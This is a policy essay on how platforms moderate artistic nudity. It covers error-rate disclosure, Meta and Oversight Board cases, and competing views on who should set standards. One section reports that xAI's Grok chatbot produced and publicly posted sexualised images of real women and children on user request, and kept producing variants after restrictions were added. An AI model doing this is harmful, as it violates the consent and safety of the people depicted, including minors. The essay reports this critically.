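The work of measuring error rates is a weaker objection for art than for moderation in general. Agarwal and colleagues warn that separate figures for every policy, country, language and product would require a huge number of measurements, but most nude pictures don't need a breakdown by language. If a platform tested its software on 1,000 randomly chosen permitted artworks and the software flagged 35%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Three people who each spent a minute per picture could label the set in a total of 50 hours. Eight such sets, for different kinds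 of art, would take 400 hours, and Meta has around 4,600 reviewers for material that doesn't depend on language. Finding a fair sample would be harder than labelling it, because Meta's reviewers don't record when they allow something as art.

A more serious worry is that companies would improve the published number without fixing the problem. A platform could lower its false positive rate for art by letting more pornography through, by rejecting more appeals if it calculates the rate from them, or by narrowing its definition of art to exclude difficult works. A company that has to announce a target will probably choose one it is sure to meet. Agarwal and colleagues suggest requiring platforms to publish the target they use internally, explain any revision, and specify in advance which posts the target covers. Publishing recall alongside the false positive rate would expose a platform that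 had lowered the rate just by becoming more lenient.

Regulators could also prescribe a poor method and lock everyone into it. Agarwal and colleagues would rather make companies disclose their method than impose one. Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly favours soft guidelines on methods and timeframes over a template that everyone follows blindly. However, if every company chooses its own method, the results are hard to compare, as with TikTok's two accuracy figures. A reasonable compromise would let platforms choose their main measure but have them all run the same small test on art.

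Discussing the image bank that kept deleting the Colombian police cartoon, Meta has also argued that error rates could confuse people, and PPC Land's mistake shows that they can. A sentence explaining the rate's numerator and denominator would prevent much of that confusion.

### What a useful disclosure for art would contain

To interpret a published error rate, readers need the exact wording of the criterion that applied on the test date, including any internal guidance on what counts as art, and the name and version of the model that applied it. They also need to know how the platform treats photographs and digital drawings. Otherwise they can't tell whether a low error rate comes from good software or from a rule that forbids most of the difficult pictures.

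The platform would then explain who chose and labelled the test images, what the labellers could see besides the picture, and how often they agreed. Majumdar and colleagues do most of this for their Bluesky test, and report an agreement score of 0.81 between labellers. For art, it would help to collect two labels for each picture, one for what the platform's rule requires and one for what people outside the company think it should require. Comparing the two would separate classifier errors from alleged errors in the rule.

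The platform should report separate error rates for paintings, sculptures, photographs and digital drawings, because a single rate for "art" could look good if the sample were mostly landscapes. It should also compare error rates for nudes of women and men, and of people with different skin tones, ages and body types, since LAION's detector flagged women much more often than men in ordinary photographs. Appeals can't replace this comparison. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their counts can't show whether a system discriminates, because that requires comparing how it treats different people. Labellers can't always tell a person's gender from a picture, so the figures should include an "unclear" category.

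The platform would publish false positive and false negative rates for each kind of work, with the number of pictures used to calculate each rate. It would also report what happened to flagged pictures, because an age limit harms an artist much less than a deletion.

Finally, it would follow one group of decisions through the appeals process and report how many people could appeal, how many did, how many won, how long it took, and how often new evidence changed the result. Removals, reduced reach and account closures need separate counts. In the first half of 2025, Instagram closed 37.2 million accounts in the EU for "account integrity", the same reason Meta later gave Emma Shapiro. It restored 2.9 million after complaints. Most of the closed accounts were presumably fake or spam, and the total does not show how many belonged to artists. An outside body could check a sample if it could see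 what the accounts had posted, but Appeals Centre Europe says platforms are unable or unwilling to provide that content in the vast majority of suspension cases.

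## Who should set the standard for art

A platform could publish every error rate an artist might want and still have the wrong rule. The cases so far differ in who wrote the standard and who suffered from its mistakes:

| Case | Who wrote the standard | Who applied it | Who bore the errors | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public nudity classifiers | Yahoo's editors, Bumble, LAION and others | Any developer who installs one | Artists, and women in ordinary photographs | The models, but few of the labels |
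| Tumblr's 2018 ban | Tumblr, probably under outside pressure | A classifier, with appeals | LGBTQ+ users and art photographers | The rule, and later a count of successful appeals |
| Images of Himba women | Meta | A classifier and reviewers | Users without extra review, and the Himba | The rule, but not the unpublished exception |
| Wampum belt | Meta | Two classifiers and two reviewers | The artist | The rule, but not the reviewers' reasons |
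| Police cartoon | Meta | Reviewers and an image bank | Everyone who posted it | Appeal results, but not total removals |
| Emma Shapiro's account | Meta | Unknown | Shapiro | The words "account integrity" |
| Bluesky's labels | Bluesky, with Hive's categories | Hive's classifier, with staff on appeal | Illustrators labelled "porn" | Thresholds, but not the moderators' rules |

Neither the artists nor the people in the pictures had a vote on the standard in any of these cases. Some people think they should have had one, while others would leave the decision to the company, its users or international law.

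An example makes the main answers easier to compare. A photographer with 200 followers, whose work no gallery has ever shown, posts a black-and-white photograph on Instagram. It shows an adult friend standing naked at a window and looking at the camera. Her breasts are visible, but the pose is not sexual. She has agreed in writing to its publication. Meta removes the photograph under its policy as of November 2026.

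### The owner's freedom to choose

Many people think that whoever runs a platform should decide what appears on it, as a newspaper editor does. In American law, the main authority for this view is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 limiting how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws.

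The Court drew on older cases about newspapers and parades. Florida couldn't make a newspaper print a politician's reply to its criticism, and Massachusetts couldn't make parade organisers admit a gay and lesbian group, even though the organisers had let in nearly everyone else. The Court thought Facebook's main feed was similar. A company that selects and ranks other people's posts produces expression of its own, and a state can't override those choices just because it wants a better balance of opinions.

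The Court didn't strike down either law. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't worked out everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. It also left open whether a state may make platforms explain each removal to the user, as the DSA does in Europe. One appeals court had thought it too burdensome to explain millions of decisions a day, while the other thought platforms could expand their existing appeals process.

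EPIC, an American privacy group, reads the decision narrowly. In its view, most of the justices agreed that the only unquestionably expressive activity is removing or demoting posts that break the platform's own guidelines. EFF supports the Court's reasoning and contrasts a platform's choice of posts with a shopping centre's choice of who may set up a table on its property.

On either reading, Meta is allowed to remove the photograph because it breaks a published rule. The comparison with an editor is a much weaker excuse for Meta's mistakes, because the reviewers who removed the wampum belt were departing from the company's editorial policy.

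The obvious objection to letting owners set the standard is that a photographer rejected by one newspaper can try another, but an artist who leaves Instagram loses an audience that took years to build. Owners also don't always choose freely, because app stores and payment companies pressure them. Defenders can reply that government control would be worse. A government that could make Instagram show nudes would have power over much else on Instagram, and governments have punished art more harshly than any platform can. Instagram can close an account, but the Cincinnati museum that showed Mapplethorpe's photographs faced criminal charges.

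That is a good argument against forcing Meta to carry the photograph, but a weaker one against making Meta explain the removal. It also doesn't show that Meta chose well. EFF defends the right of platforms to moderate and still attacked Tumblr's ban.

### Protection for minors and people shown without consent

Others start with the people a picture can hurt if it stays up. A clear recent example involves Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

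Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images, including those of men and children, over a slightly longer period. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a margin of error of about 4,500 because so few were found.

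Both counts measured whether the images were sexual, but not whether the people in them had consented. The Center's definition included people in swimwear, so it would cover the picture of himself in a bikini that Musk shared on 31 December, as the craze took off. But most of the women were not joking about themselves, and one wrote under her picture that she hadn't given permission.

X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January and soon after barred Grok's account from showing real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. People could also keep making sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website.

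The DSA already required X to assess such risks in advance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. X had treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age checks and access controls, and had rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Age limits can keep children from seeing such images, but they don't protect the children shown in them.

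A European ban on AI systems that digitally undress people began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers realistic intimate images of an identifiable person who hasn't given explicit consent, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, Faisal reports (*EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026). Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law, since the Commission still hasn't finished investigating X under the existing one.

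### The Oversight Board on a sexualised AI video

The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, a June 2026 decision, dealt with a harder case than the Grok images, which were easy to condemn. An Instagram user had posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the video the next day and two users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board asked. One of the two users told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who hadn't agreed to it and had already closed her account. Meta's specialists then left the video up but limited it to adults.

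Meta removes an intimate image as non-consensual only if something indicates that the person objects, such as a vengeful caption, a police record or a report from the person shown. A report from a friend isn't enough. Meta told the Board that it had no indication the woman was real. A victim who has left Instagram to escape such videos is unlikely to see the next one and report it.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and called AI-generated impersonation "non-consensual by default". It wanted Meta to add such impersonation to the signs it uses to identify a lack of consent, and to let people nominate friends who can report images for them. The Board conceded that Meta would occasionally remove an image made with permission if it presumed a lack of consent, but thought the harm to victims was serious enough to justify that risk.

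Meta replied in *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) that sharing a near-nude AI image doesn't always mean consent is missing. People sometimes share such images of themselves "in an affirming manner", and Meta thought an age limit was more proportionate in those cases. It also worried that false friends could report images that the person shown was happy with. Meta agreed to remove this video but was still assessing all three of the Board's recommendations as of September 2026.

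Meta's position here is hard to reconcile with what it said about the Himba. It removed those photographs because nothing showed that the women had consented, but left this video up without evidence that the woman had agreed to it, because nothing showed that she had objected. The difference comes from its policies. Meta removes pictures under its nudity rule whether or not the person consented, but needs a sign of refusal to remove them under its rule on intimate images. It therefore removes the photographer's picture even though the friend approved it in writing, and can leave up a fake video that doesn't show enough nudity to break the nudity rule.

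### Why artistic intent doesn't settle consent

Some definitions of art depend on what the maker intended, but consent has to come from the person in the picture. An artist could use software to make a nude image of a neighbour, hang the print in a gallery and sincerely mean it as a comment on surveillance. Even if the print were good art, the neighbour would not have agreed to be shown that way.

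The same is true to some extent of an oil painting based on a photograph of a clothed person. Viewers usually know that a painter can invent a body, so they are less likely to believe they have seen the neighbour naked. But the Board held that such images do harm because people share and view them, not only because people think they are real. If that is right, a painting of a very recognisable person could do some of the same harm, and Meta's exception for "real-world art" may be too generous to it.

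Critics of a protection-first approach can say that a ban on nudity protects the wrong people. It catches the friend at the window but misses the woman in the tight dress and the many Grok images of people in bikinis. According to Are, Instagram also presents "brand safety", which protects its own image with advertisers, as if it were user safety.

Defenders can answer that moderators can't tell from a photograph whether its subject consented, so a rough rule based on what they can see, such as a nipple, may prevent more abuse than a precise rule they can't apply. Meta can also restore a photograph it wrongly removed, but nobody can recall an intimate picture once others have saved it. This seems a fair reason to be cautious about a nude photograph of unknown origin, though it becomes much weaker once the photographer has sent in the release form.

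### An exception for art

Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver want platforms to treat art as a special case to safeguard freedom of expression. They also propose that several groups, not just the companies, share in governing the platforms.

Supporters of an exception for artistic nudity can accept most of the reasons for restricting nudity, such as keeping a general social network from filling with pornography, and still think art is valuable enough to justify some extra trouble. Similarly, under American law, a work with serious artistic value can't be obscene. Meta already makes an exception for paintings and sculptures, so it would only have to extend it to photographs, perhaps on condition that the model agreed.

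It is hard to decide who counts as an artist. A reviewer with only a minute to decide will look for a museum, a catalogue or a famous name, and an unknown photographer may have none of these. Meta's leniency towards a British art institution's photographs of a naked man suggests that reviewers would favour established institutions.

Platforms could accept evidence that doesn't depend on fame, such as a short statement about the work, other pictures from the series and the signed form. Artists, including obscure ones, could sit on the panel that hears appeals. These changes would probably save the photograph. They would also save some pictures whose makers had merely learned to write an artist's statement. Supporters of an exception should accept that, because insisting on proof that pornographers can't imitate will protect mainly established artists.

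### The same rule for every body

Other critics ask why a naked body should have to be art to stay online. Platform researcher Are, who posts her own pole dancing, argues that Instagram turns value judgements into policy. In her account, its vague rules reflect the wishes of advertisers, American puritanism and a stigma against sex work. She cites leaked memos, which Salty reported on in 2019, as evidence that Instagram based its nudity guidelines on advertising guidelines from the lingerie brand Victoria's Secret.

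John Cabot University's *Digital Delights and Disturbances* reports that Are told students there that celebrities such as Kim Kardashian can post images alluding to nudity, while smaller accounts disappear from view for posting similar ones. She connected this with "whorephobia", the stigma against sex workers. Lingg's *Caring about queer-feminist artists on social media* draws on interviews with five artists in Austria and Germany and criticises platforms for classifying content as "undesired".

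From this point of view, an art exception makes the unfairness worse. Nudes by Titian or a famous photographer would stay up because museums have already approved them, while an amateur's self-portrait, a queer couple's holiday picture or a stripper's publicity photograph would come down even if it showed just as much. Eaton's argument that the distinction between erotic art and pornography has class origins supports the suspicion that people have long used the word "art" to favor images that institutions approve over equally explicit ones.

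Some feminist critics would keep the distinction between artistic nudity and explicit material. Riccio and Oliver (2024), in *A Techno-Feminist Perspective on the Algorithmic Censorship of Artistic Nudity*, describe the challenge as telling the two apart.

Equal treatment may be the most attractive of the six answers for the photographer. The picture would stay up for the same reason as a selfie the friend took in the same pose, and nobody would have to decide whether it was art.

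The evidence for unequal treatment is weaker than the argument. In describing her research, Are calls it academic activism in the service of sex workers, and five interviews can't show how often Instagram treats a dancer worse than a museum. Someone could test this by posting the same permitted nudes from two new accounts, one made to look like a small gallery's and the other like a stripper's, and comparing how Instagram treats them.

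Equal treatment also doesn't determine how much a platform should allow, since Meta could treat all bodies equally by removing men's nipples and Titian's nudes as well. And an equal rule can have unequal effects. A 2024 study by the charity Internet Matters, which the Oversight Board cites, found that 99% of nude deepfakes featured women and girls, so women would suffer most if a looser rule made abuse harder to catch.

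Supporters could reply that Meta should deal with abuse by checking consent instead of banning images of women's bare chests. They could also point out that if Meta had to apply the same rules to Kardashian and the Vienna museums as to strippers, people it can't easily ignore would have a reason to object to strict rules.

Smaller reforms can disappoint. After a campaign by Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black plus-size model, Meta changed its rule on pictures of people holding their breasts. According to Are, leaked memos later revealed new norms about breast squeezing that could lead to further censorship.

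### Choice by users and communities

Adults disagree about nudity and probably always will, but labels like Bluesky's could let each person decide what to see without settling the argument. A photographer would label a nude photograph "nudity", and people who dislike nudes would hide it. Communities could also set their own rules, so a life-drawing forum could allow the photograph and a forum for parents could refuse it.

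Letting viewers choose what to hide works well for offence, which they can avoid by not looking, but it doesn't protect people whom a picture shows against their will. If a million strangers hide a fake nude of a woman but her colleagues don't, the strangers' choices haven't helped her.

Supporters of user choice can answer that a platform could enforce fixed rules about children and consent and leave the rest to its users. Bluesky already does something like this, since users can't switch off its takedowns.

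That division is sensible, and letting users choose reduces the number of disputes about art. But someone at the centre still has to set a standard by writing the fixed rules, naming the categories and picking the defaults.

### Human-rights standards

The Oversight Board instead says platforms should follow international human-rights law. Its supporters think a company with users almost everywhere shouldn't apply one country's morals.

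The Board used its three-part test both to restore the photographs of Himba women and to take down the AI video. In the second case, it rejected a label saying that AI had made the video because a label wouldn't stop people from sharing and watching it. It also rejected an age limit because adults could still share the video.

Critics can object that states wrote these standards for states, and that words such as "necessary" leave much room for judgement. The Board's members disagreed when they applied the test to the picture of the Karo woman. Meta also follows the test only because it promised to, and after *Moody* an American state would struggle to require this on its main feeds. The best reply is that judges disagree too. A reasoned decision at least gives people an argument they can challenge, and Emma Shapiro didn't get one from Meta.

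Removing the photograph would probably fail this test. Meta's rule is clear and privacy is a legitimate aim, but removing the picture entirely seems unnecessary when the friend has agreed in writing and Meta could set an age limit instead. Meta could respond that it can't check a consent form for every nude before deciding. If the Board accepted that, the photographer would have a right to a proper appeal, but not to keep the picture up in the meantime.

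### Whether a picture can show consent

The friend is looking at the camera. In the Himba case, the Board treated a similar gaze, together with local custom, as a sign of consent. It did not treat anything the woman did in the AI video that way. The two decisions are consistent because a photograph records something about how its subject behaved, while software can make anyone appear to smile at the camera.

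This distinction will get harder to use, because a moderator who can't tell whether a picture came from a camera also can't tell whether the gaze in it means anything. The Board has asked Meta to adopt content credentials, information attached to a file that records how someone made or edited it. These could help show that the picture came from a camera, but not that the friend agreed to its publication, so art photographers will probably depend more on signed consent forms.

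Europe's new rule for AI systems sets a much stricter standard for consent than the Board did for the Himba photographs. Faisal quotes the standard as consent that is "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", which no facial expression could meet.

### Which mistake is worse

People who put protection first would rather lose some good photographs than leave an abusive one online. Many artists have the opposite preference. Which choice does less harm depends partly on how many of the photographs are abusive. If 2% of nude photographs like this one lack the subject's consent, then 1,000 of them include 20 abusive photographs and 980 harmless ones. Removing them all is worthwhile only if leaving one abusive photograph online does more harm than 49 wrongful removals.

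One person might think an abusive photograph does 100 times as much harm as a wrongful removal, and another 500 times. Both would remove the photographs. Now suppose Meta asks for release forms, and only one in 1,000 photographs with a form lacks consent. Removing the photographs with forms would be worthwhile only if one abusive photograph did more harm than 999 wrongful removals, so both people would leave them up.

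They now agree about what to do, though they still disagree about how bad the two mistakes are. Nobody has published the real percentages, and collecting them could settle more disputes about art photography than further argument about censorship would.

### One default for the whole world

A platform owner who claims an editor's freedom can apply one rule everywhere. The Board accepts a single test but expects its results to vary by place. One objection is that platforms carry American rules abroad. For example, they responded to the American law FOSTA by restricting nudity worldwide.

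Respecting local culture can mean removing more content as well as less. Experts told the Oversight Board that many platforms define sexual harm by Western standards, which focus on nudity and sex acts. In some conservative communities, a fake video of a fully clothed woman in public with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. If Meta took local culture into account, it would leave up more pictures of bare-chested Himba women but also remove more pictures of fully clothed women.

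Meta also could not simply apply the rules of the country where the viewer lives. The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, told the Board about Pakistani women in Italy and Britain who were targeted with AI-generated abuse and later murdered in honour killings. Italian rules would not have helped a moderator recognise the danger they were in. A worldwide rule requiring people's consent to intimate pictures of themselves is easier to defend than one about nipples, though moderators would still need local knowledge to recognise what is intimate.

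### Whether a label is milder than removal

A warning label and an age limit would suit the photographer fairly well, because adults could still find the photograph and the photographer would keep the account and its 200 followers. People who want equal treatment would accept this less readily, because labelling the friend's chest but not a man's repeats the judgement they object to.

The label's wording also matters. "Sensitive" is a mild warning, but "porn" could put off a gallery owner seeing an unknown photographer's work for the first time. If the label also keeps the picture out of recommendations, an artist with 200 followers loses nearly everyone who might have discovered it, while a museum with a million followers is barely affected.

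A label doesn't undo the harm to someone who never agreed to the picture. The woman in the AI video needed Meta to take it down. If the friend at the window had never signed the form, she would also need her photograph taken down, however good the photograph was.
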